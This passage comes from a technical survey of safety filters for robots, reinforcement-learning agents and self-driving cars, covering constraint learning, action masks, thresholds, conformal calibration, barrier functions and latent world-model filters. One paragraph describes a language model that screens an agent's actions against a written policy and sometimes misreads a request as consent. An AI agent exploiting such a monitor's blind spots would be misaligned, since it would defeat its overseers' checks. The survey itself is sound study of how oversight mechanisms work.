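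Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, create artificial versions of the missing bad examples. Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, predicts the outcomes, and keeps the changes that should have earned more reward. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these higher-reward alternatives must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a perfect demonstrator and exact predictions, and use it as an approximation elsewhere. If the demonstrator overlooked a shortcut, the method would treat that shortcut as forbidden.

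In one test, the form of the limit was known and only a single number had to be learned. A simulated four-legged robot was not allowed to move backward past position −3. The new method put the limit at −2.05, which would block about a metre of permitted positions, in the simulator's units. An older method put it at −3.99, which would allow about a metre of forbidden ones. On three other simulated robots, the new method came within 0.02 of the true value.

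Recovering a whole map of forbidden areas is harder. Zhang and colleagues scored each learned map by dividing the area that both it and the true map mark as unsafe by the area that either marks. Across four mazes, their method averaged 0.71, while two older methods averaged 0.43 and 0.38. A robot that planned its routes with the better maps still spent between 4% and 9% of its steps in forbidden areas. Even with the true map, it spent between 0% and 6% of its steps there, because its controller sometimes cut across corners.

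### Predicting which actions are valid

Some developers have an exact mask in the simulator but not on the real machine, where the facts behind the rules may be hard or impossible to obtain. Huang and Ontañón's agents did worse when their mask was removed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing mask with a prediction. During training, the agent uses the true mask, and its network also learns to predict whether the rules would allow each action. At deployment, the agent may take any action whose predicted probability of being valid is above 0.5.

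The main test was Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are usually valid. An agent trained only with the mask had an average return of 45.6, which fell to −0.9 without it. An agent that had also learned to predict which actions are valid averaged 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one.

Training without any mask gave about the same result, 43.9, but Zabounidis and colleagues analyse a drawback. Climbing down to the next floor is invalid almost everywhere, so training keeps lowering its score. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the score also falls at the ladder, where the action is valid. The action's probability there dropped from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and recovered only much later.

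The predictor was right 99% of the time, but with 43 actions to judge, about a third of all states would contain at least one mistake if errors were independent. Overall accuracy is also nearly useless for an action that is rarely valid. A predictor that always marked climbing down as invalid would almost never be wrong, but the agent could never leave the first floor. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore give more weight in training to errors that would change what the agent does. A standard method without this weighting led to a return of 21.2 under predicted masks, about half the return with it.

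An invalid action in Craftax does nothing, so these scores measure lost progress, not harm. If a wrongly allowed action could make a robot break something, the predictor would need to meet a much stricter standard. The training labels come from hand-written rules, so a predictor that learns the labels perfectly will repeat any mistakes in those rules.

### Prompting a language model with a policy

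A developer can also ask a language model to judge each proposed action against a written policy, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. This method needs no records of violations, because the model relies on its general training and any examples in the prompt.

The output may be a word such as "block", a rating that the model writes out, or the probability it assigns to "block" as its next word. If that probability is 0.2 and the probability of "allow" is 0.6, the developer can divide 0.2 by their sum to get a score of 0.25. This score is how likely the model is to write "block" if it writes one of those two words. It does not mean that a quarter of such actions are harmful, and rewording the policy may change it. The model typically errs by misinterpreting text, as when Anthropic's checker treats a request as consent.

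### From a score to a decision

Most of these models need a *threshold*, a score at which the filter starts to block. Lowering the threshold for a danger score reduces the miss rate and raises the false-block rate.

If the score is a true probability of harm, the best threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. Let *H* be the loss from allowing a harmful action and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. When the probability of harm is *p*, blocking is better if *p* · *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *B*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). If losing a file is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing to delete it, the filter should block at any probability above 0.01.

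Few learned scores can be read as probabilities. A safety critic's value is discounted, and a language model's score depends on wording. Even methods for the same task can use different scales, so no single cut-off would have suited all the learned maps that Zhang and colleagues compared. To compare the methods fairly, they had to mark the highest-scoring 15% of positions on each map as unsafe. Developers usually set the threshold by looking at the errors it produces on labelled examples.

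*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how large the trade-off can be. In the simulation, a filter checks each push on a ball in a maze and brakes the ball if it predicts a collision with a wall or a movable block. One filter received the block's position, and another received only the ball's position and velocity.

| Target miss rate | Safe actions blocked, block's position known | Safe actions blocked, block's position unknown |
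|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 37.7% | 69.2% |
| 2% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| 5% | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 8.2% |

Changing a filter's threshold selects a different entry in the same column. Improving the column's values requires a different filter, with better information or better training. The form of the information also matters, as a filter with a specially trained camera model blocked just 16.1% of safe actions at the 2% target.

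### When dangerous actions are rare

The share of a checker's blocks that are correct depends on its error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of proposed actions that are dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and the checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It catches 18 of the 20 dangerous actions, but it also blocks 1% of the 9,980 harmless ones, or about 100. Only about 15% of its roughly 118 blocks are correct.

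Lowering the miss rate would hardly change the share of blocked actions that are harmful. If the checker caught all 20 harmful actions, the share would rise to about 17%. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 64%, because the checker would then block only about 10 harmless actions.

The same checker would look excellent on a test set where half the actions are dangerous, because 99% of its blocks would be right. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The checker decides 99.0% of the 10,000 cases correctly, but a checker that allowed everything would score 99.8%. Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of blocks to be right depends on how disruptive each block is and how much harm the correct ones prevent. Stopping five or six harmless actions for each harmful one is worthwhile if the harm is a lost database and each block takes someone a few seconds to review, but not if each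 block halts a long job overnight.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps one kind of error within a stated limit. The limit holds for any score, even a bad one. Mootz and colleagues used this method to choose the thresholds in the table above.

For the 2% target, they took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded episodes held out from training and computed the filter's score for each action. With *n* dangerous examples and a target miss rate δ, the procedure multiplies δ by *n* + 1, rounds down to get *k*, and sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest score. Here 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, so *k* is 11, and the filter blocks every action that scores at or above the 11th lowest score.

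The only assumption is that the new dangerous action and the 598 examples are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new action's score is then equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The filter lets the action through only if it ranks among the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or about 1.8%. This limit on misses is the same for a poor critic as for a good one, but a poor critic usually blocks more safe actions to meet it.

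The procedure guarantees that a dangerous action of the same kind as the calibration examples gets through at most 2% of the time, averaged over the random draw of those examples and of the new case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this kind of average guarantee *marginal*. A particular developer's miss rate may be higher than 2%. The smallest sample that allows a 2% target is 49 dangerous examples, with the threshold at the lowest score among them. About one in seven developers who did this would end up with a true miss rate above 4%. At the base rate of the previous example, finding even 49 dangerous actions would mean labelling about 24,500 proposals.

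The average also covers all kinds of danger, so it can hide a high miss rate for one kind. One of the camera-based filters that Mootz and colleagues tested had lost track of the movable block. It let through only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but 15.3% of those that the block caused. Limiting the chance of missing each dangerous action also doesn't keep a long run safe, because small risks add up, as they do under a probabilistic shield.

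A developer should also check which error the guarantee covers. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its threshold using normal runs of a two-armed robot. This limits false alarms but not missed failures.

None of this carries over to a new setting, because the new cases may not resemble the examples. The robot paper lists worn hardware, sensor drift and different operators as possible causes. Changing the filter can also be a cause. According to *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, using a calibration result to change the filter alters the situations the car gets into. The developer then needs to calibrate again or find another bound. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes, and they leave extending the guarantee to pushes proposed by a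 planner for future work.

Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable either, since each depends on the last. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore adjusts the threshold during operation. After each step, its method checks whether the critic overestimated safety by more than the current margin. With a target error rate of 20% and the paper's chosen learning rate, each error makes the filter stricter by lowering the error rate it tolerates by 4 percentage points. Each step without an error raises that rate by 1 point. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error, so the long-run error rate approaches 20% even if conditions change. Individual errors still happen, and the method needs them to adapt.

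The test used a simulated car that drives to goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps. With no filter, the car spent an average of 287 steps in states that the critic rated unsafe and reached 5.9 goals. A fixed threshold reduced these to 140 steps and 1.2 goals, and the adaptive threshold, with a 10% target, reduced them to 20 steps and 0.8 goals. The unsafe-step counts are based on the critic's own ratings, not collisions. The adaptive method also relies on those ratings, adjusting the threshold by comparing one estimate with the next, so it can't correct an error if the critic misjudges an obstacle in the same way at both steps.

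## What happened when robots used each kind of filter?

Researchers have tested hand-written constraints on robot arms mainly against collisions, and learned constraints against hazards that people recognise in a picture but can't easily define. This is because people can write a formula for the distance between an arm and a bottle, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether an open bag of sweets is about to spill.

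### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a safety margin *h* that must not shrink faster than a set rate. The margin is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. In the simplest version, the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α · *h*

where α is a rate constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink.

Suppose *h* is the distance from the gripper to an obstacle minus 0.10 m, and α is 10 per second. At a distance of 0.15 m, *h* is 0.05 m, so the gripper may approach at no more than α*h* = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 m/s. If the robot's policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s. At 0.11 m the limit is 0.1 m/s. The limit reaches zero when *h* does, so the gripper can keep getting closer to the 0.10 m line without crossing it. The filter doesn't change any sideways motion in the same command, because sideways motion doesn't reduce the distance at that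 moment.

A small optimisation program finds the permitted command nearest to the proposed one, which makes this filter a form of projection. Each additional obstacle adds an inequality. Unlike the shield for the water tank, this filter doesn't have to list every state, but somebody has to supply *h*, and some available command must always satisfy the rule.

The proof also assumes continuous time, but a real controller sends commands at intervals. At 20 commands a second, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.025 m between commands, which is half the margin in the example. At five commands a second, it would travel 0.10 m and cross the limit before the next command.

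### AEGIS

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and outputs movements of a robot arm. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter to such a model and named the system AEGIS. It uses a rate constant of 10, as in the example, and works without retraining the model.

AEGIS first locates the obstacle. A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and an image of the scene, and names the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points in space, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points. Another ellipsoid encloses the end of the arm, and *h* is the gap between the two. The constraint is therefore hand-written, but it relies on learned models to identify and locate the obstacle.

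Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built. It has 16 household tasks, each with two obstacle placements and 50 episodes per placement, for 1,600 episodes in all. They ran the benchmark once with the arm limited to changes of position and once with rotation allowed as well.

| Tasks and movements | Collisions avoided, no filter | Collisions avoided, AEGIS | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, AEGIS |
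|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, position only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| All, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks, position only | 12.8% | 79.6% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Long tasks, with rotation | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Overall, the filter helped the robot finish its tasks. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. But a collision didn't end an episode, so the arm hit something in some of the completed tasks.

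On long tasks with rotation, completion fell by eight percentage points. A likely cause is a side effect that Hu and colleagues describe. Steering around an obstacle can leave the arm in a position that was rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may then behave erratically. This is more likely to happen during a task with several stages.

### Why there were collisions despite a proof

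Hu and colleagues prove that the end of the arm will not collide with the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the end of the arm. With rotation, 31.1% of episodes still had a collision. They attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or made it too small. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which on a tall bottle could well include the real top.

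The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm. The forearm can knock a glass off the table even if the gripper stays a safe distance from the glass.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured both causes. Their filter keeps most of AEGIS's design but puts five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm. The table gives the share of SafeLIBERO episodes with a collision.

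| Part of the arm guarded | Obstacle located by cameras | Obstacle's exact shape and position known |
|---|---|---|
| End only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Giving the filter exact information about the obstacle prevented more collisions than guarding more of the arm did, but even with both, one episode in seven had a collision. Several features of the design may explain the remaining collisions. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and the filter only approximates how each link will move in response to a command. When no command satisfies every inequality, the program runs the policy's original command unchanged. It could stop the arm instead, though stopping isn't always safe when the obstacle is moving.

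Agarwal and Raghunathan also found a perception error that did not show in the overall collision rate. Around a moving obstacle, the filter's collision rate was 22.4% whether the vision-language model named the obstacle or the researchers supplied a corrected name. In six of the 624 episodes, the model gave the same plausible wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object.

### Guarding the whole arm and what it holds

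*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) computes the distance from every moving link of a robot arm to every obstacle. Because picking something up changes the arm's shape, it adds the held object to the protected shape once the gripper has closed on it. In 97.4% of SafeLIBERO episodes, the robot moved no object unrelated to its task by more than a centimetre. Under the same conditions, the figure was 70.9% with AEGIS and 21.3% without a filter.

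Both additions were necessary. When Zhen and colleagues left out the held object, the rate fell to 77.5%, and when they guarded only the end of the arm and the held object, it fell to 68.4%. Guarding against every object in the scene, while still modelling the end of the arm as AEGIS's simple ellipsoid, raised the rate from 72.9% to 82.8% but lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 55.6% to 46.3%.

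The simulator told all of these filters which objects the task required the robot to touch, so the results don't account for a real robot misidentifying those objects, as it could. The accompanying proof also has gaps. It doesn't cover the moment of grasping, when the newly held object may already be too close to something else. In addition, the program that runs on the robot may relax the barrier rule, at a penalty, when it can't find a command that satisfies the rule.

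The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space, so obstacles don't need to be named. It computes a smooth margin from the map and checks it at hundreds of points on the arm and on any held object. The filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS. Without the points on the held object, the rate was only 76.7%.

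AEGIS nevertheless completed more tasks than the whole-arm filter in this comparison, 68.1% against 55.5%. Most of the difference comes from tasks that AEGIS completed after a collision. Without a collision, AEGIS completed 54.4% of tasks and the whole-arm filter completed 52.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Which filter is better therefore depends on whether a collision is worse than an unfinished task.

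All four studies used SafeLIBERO but counted collisions differently. According to Agarwal and Raghunathan, the published AEGIS code counts a collision in any episode where the obstacle moves more than a millimetre.

| Study | What counts as a collision | Avoided, no filter | Avoided, AEGIS | Avoided, study's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, with rotation | Obstacle moves more than 1 mm | 17.1% | 68.9% | Same as AEGIS |
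| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Obstacle moves more than 1 mm | 16.6% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Any object outside the task moves more than 10 mm | 21.3% | 70.9% | 97.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible shapes overlap, or the obstacle moves with no recorded contact | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |

AEGIS has similar results in all four, which is good evidence that its benefit is real, at least in this simulator. The last column is harder to compare because, for example, Agarwal and Raghunathan's system had to name the obstacle itself, whereas Zhen and colleagues took the roles of the task objects from the simulator.

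There is less evidence from physical arms. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without, on four tasks with a bottle or box in the way. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a full-sized arm that moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. The safety margin stayed positive throughout.

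### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move into the robot's way during the episode. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76% of episodes without a filter and in 71% with a filter that kept its first estimate of the obstacle's position. On one group the fixed estimate didn't help, with collisions in 90.5% of episodes against 90.0% without a filter. The barrier formula was still correct, but the filter applied it to a position the obstacle had left.

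The paper's own filter updates every object's position at each step and reduced collisions to 27%. It identifies the object the robot is supposed to touch using an attention head, a small component of the vision-language-action model that concentrates on the part of the image containing the object the arm is heading for. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle. But on long tasks with a stationary obstacle in the arm's path, collisions occurred in 39.5% of episodes with this filter, compared with 14.0% with the fixed estimate. The fixed estimate used perfect information from the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

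Detecting an obstacle more often isn't enough by itself. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a version that detected the obstacle repeatedly. To reject false detections, a hand-written check accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted one. When the obstacle moved 300 mm, the check also rejected correct positions, and the collision rate was 30.1%, almost the same as the 30.3% with no updates. Tracking the obstacle's movement from image to image reduced the collision rate to 22.4%.

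### Filters that learn inside a world model

All these filters need a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A hand-written rule would need the position of the Skittles in the bag, which the cameras can't see, and a model of how a soft bag moves. Their filter, LatentSafe, learns from recordings instead.

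The researchers recorded 1,300 runs. The arm moved randomly in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag cleanly in 150, and spilled sweets in another 150. They then labelled the images that showed a spill.

They trained a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will see next, on the recordings. It compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* *z*, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. A *failure classifier* ℓ(*z*), trained on the labels, gives safe states a positive score and failures a negative one, but it recognises a spill only after it has happened.

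The *value function* V(*z*) provides the warning. It satisfies

V(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of V(*z*′) }

where *z*′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action *a*. V(*z*) is the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose the current score is 0.6, and the robot has two actions, which lead to states with values of −0.5 and 0.3. The robot can choose the better one, so V is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.3. If both actions led to negative values, V would be negative even though nothing had spilled yet.

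States with negative values correspond to the hopeless states that a shield finds by working backwards, but a neural network estimates these values from predicted transitions, so there is no proof that they are correct. The network is trained on sequences that the world model generates, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets during training.

A *fallback policy* learns to choose the action with the highest value. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

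In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't detect the problem until step 28, when they had fallen.

Across 50 starting positions, the robot toppled a block in 36% of runs without a filter and 20% with LatentSafe, and it completed all the other runs. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a safety critic that used the same world model and classifier. With the critic's threshold at 0.1, the robot toppled a block in 28% of runs and left 4% unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a toppled block to 22% but raised the unfinished share to 70%.

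On the real arm, the LatentSafe filter was tested with a policy that had learned to lift a bag of sweets by its closed end, from demonstrations in which people did this while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which means 4 of 15 runs instead of 11. It didn't interfere with a better-trained policy, which lost only one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter.

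### How unfamiliar states came to look safe

LatentSafe depends on its world model, and errors in that model can make the filter miss failures or intervene unnecessarily. In one simulation, Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of a car's training data. The filter then treated positions as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car, an error that leads to unnecessary interventions.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example, again with a simulated car. The training images never showed the car inside a certain forbidden rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

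The jump happens because a world model tends to generate scenes like those in its training data, even when the action is unlike anything in that data. Checking whether the predicted scene looks familiar is therefore a poor test. In a related experiment, a filter using this check recognised only 56% of the unsafe states.

Seo and colleagues check the transition instead. In their filter, UNISafe, several networks each predict the next latent state from the same current state and action. Their predictions tend to differ where training data were scarce. UNISafe uses conformal prediction on familiar runs to set a threshold for this disagreement, and counts any transition that exceeds it as a failure. The value function then learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. In the same car experiment, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states. The calibration limits how often UNISafe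 flags familiar transitions, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the filter catches.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pluck the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Completed safely | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
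| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe, but it overrode five times as many actions and left more tasks unfinished. A filter using a cruder measure of uncertainty, which also responds to randomness in the task that more training data would not remove, prevented slightly more failures but left the robot stuck in more than a quarter of the runs.

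One run in five still failed with UNISafe. Its networks can all make the same wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues point out that the world model can mispredict even a familiar transition. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. As the errors grow, the filter considers a wider range of states around the prediction and bases its safety estimate on the worst one.

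A world model can also discard important information when it compresses an image, as happened with the filter described earlier that lost track of a movable block. Mootz and colleagues distinguish three ways of using the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, or training a separate image encoder on the labels alone. The first approach can't recover information the world model has discarded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies hazards such as heat that a camera captures only partly. It includes the labels in the world model's training so that the latent state should retain the safety information.

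UNISafe's 20% failure rate can't be ranked against the 31% of episodes in which AEGIS had a collision. A failure in UNISafe was a fallen block, and the robots failed in 41% of runs without a filter. In AEGIS it was a nudged obstacle, and the robots failed in 83% of runs without a filter. LatentSafe's two results, 20% and 30%, can't be ranked against each other either, because they come from different block tasks.

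### Robots that stay safe but don't finish

Both kinds of filter can leave a robot stuck. With ellipsoids on the wrist and forearm, Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulated arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task in 21.9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% without a filter. Wilkinson and colleagues describe runs in which the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter wouldn't let the arm touch. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a robot with a learned filter jittered in front of obstacles because its controller followed a fixed plan and kept proposing the blocked movement. In other runs, the filter pushed the gripper into a position where it could no longer grasp the block.

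Switching to a fallback policy makes this worse, since the fallback does not account for the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaces the switch with a barrier rule on the learned value. The rule accepts an action if the value after it is at least a set fraction, such as 85%, of the best value the robot could have. The filter checks up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds and runs the acceptable one closest to the policy's proposal.

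LatentSafe's value function doesn't suit this rule. Its classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so its score is almost equally high for every safe state and drops sharply at the edge of failure. Nearly all actions then look equally good until it is too late for a small correction. The researchers therefore penalise steep changes in the classifier's score during training, which makes the score fall gradually as a failure approaches, without any extra labels. They also train the value function on the behaviour of both the task policy and the fallback. Without the task policy's behaviour, the training data would contain few ordinary actions, such as dragging the bag across the table. In one test, a filter trained without that behaviour let the bag spill in 20% of trials.

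They repeated the Skittles task with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier rule, original classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier rule, gradual classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot lifted the bag safely no more often than before. With the barrier rule and the gradual classifier, the filter guided the arm to a better grasp, and the success rate doubled. This method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function are all learned. With it, the robot stalled only from one starting position, where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one. Sixty percent of trials from that position stalled, in some cases because the filter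 had moved the arm somewhere the policy hadn't learned to continue from.

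## How do driving systems use written rules and learned safety judgements?

Most obstacles in the robot-arm tests stood still, and the arm could usually stop. A car, however, shares the road with drivers it can't control. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, no manoeuvre can guarantee that a neighbouring car won't swerve into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposes *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of written constraints under which a self-driving car should never cause a collision and should be able to cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not aim to prevent every collision. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

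Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or force a way through. The driver should also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever that won't cause another. RSS turns the first rule into a formula for the safe following distance.

### The safe following distance

Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The safe distance is the length of road the rear car needs to stop, minus the length the front car needs:

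*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed and *ρ* is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during the response time and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

In the table's example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s².

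| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed while responding | 20 × 0.5 = 10 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance because it speeds up | ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) | Its braking distance from the new speed of 21 m/s | 21² / 8 = 55.1 m |
| *u*² / (2*B*) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 20² / 16 = 25 m |

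The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car to accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, then requires it to brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the formula leaves enough room to end it without a collision. With several vehicles nearby, the car can apply the rule to each one separately and obey the strictest limit.

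*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of RSS with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. It also translates the verified model into Python code so that the proof applies to the code too.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

If the developer assumes that the car will brake by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the safe distance to 22 m. The formula and the proof are the same, but the rule lets the car follow almost twice as closely. If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

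The front car's maximum braking rate, *B*, is harder to set, because the car behind can't know how good the front car's brakes are. If *B* is 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the original example rises from 40 m to 45 m. If *B* has no limit, the last term disappears and the distance is 65 m, as though every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow under this rule. They want regulators to choose the numbers, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

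The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has standardised part of this choice. According to its working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving, IEEE 2846, published in 2022, defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model must consider in each of a set of driving scenarios. One such assumption is how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE 3321 gives guidance on finding and validating values for these assumptions, so a developer still has to justify a figure such as 8 m/s².

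IEEE 2846 doesn't cover errors of perception or prediction, and the working group states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Masking lane changes

A lane change involves several other vehicles at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) presents an action mask for an agent that can move to the left lane, move to the right lane or stay in its own.

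Before each decision, a program computes every position each nearby vehicle could reach at each moment over the next few seconds. It includes every movement that is physically possible and consistent with basic traffic rules, such as the rule against driving backward on a motorway, even if the driver is unlikely to make it. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s can brake by up to 8 m/s² and accelerate by up to 4 m/s². After one second it will be between 21 and 27 m ahead of where it started, and after two seconds between 34 and 58 m. The stretch of road it might occupy grows from 6 m to 24 m, plus the length of the car in each case.

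A planner then looks for a path up to 2.7 seconds long for each manoeuvre and adds an emergency stop to the end. The car never carries out this stop. The planner uses it to check that the manoeuvre won't leave the car in a position where a collision is unavoidable. The mask removes a manoeuvre if the car would leave the road or overlap with any position that another vehicle could reach at the same moment. If no manoeuvre passes, a verified cruise controller takes over.

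The researchers trained and tested agents on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways. For each task, they replaced one recorded vehicle with the agent and made that vehicle's final position the goal. Agents with the mask caused no collisions in training or testing. This result excludes collisions caused by other vehicles, which can't react to the agent because their movements are recorded, so one could still run into it from behind. Agents with the mask also learned faster than those without it, which needed three million training steps.

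The agent's reward also penalised following too closely. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff assumed a reaction time of 0.32 s and braking of 11.5 m/s² for every vehicle, which is far less cautious than the RSS example. For two cars at 20 m/s, their formula gives a safe distance of 6.4 m, about a sixth of the 40 m above.

Later work widened the range of situations that the predictions cover. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) includes road users that might be hidden from the car's sensors, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) extends the mask to city lane changes and intersections. Allowing for more hidden road users makes the mask safer but leaves the agent fewer manoeuvres.

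### From rule-based planners to learned scorers

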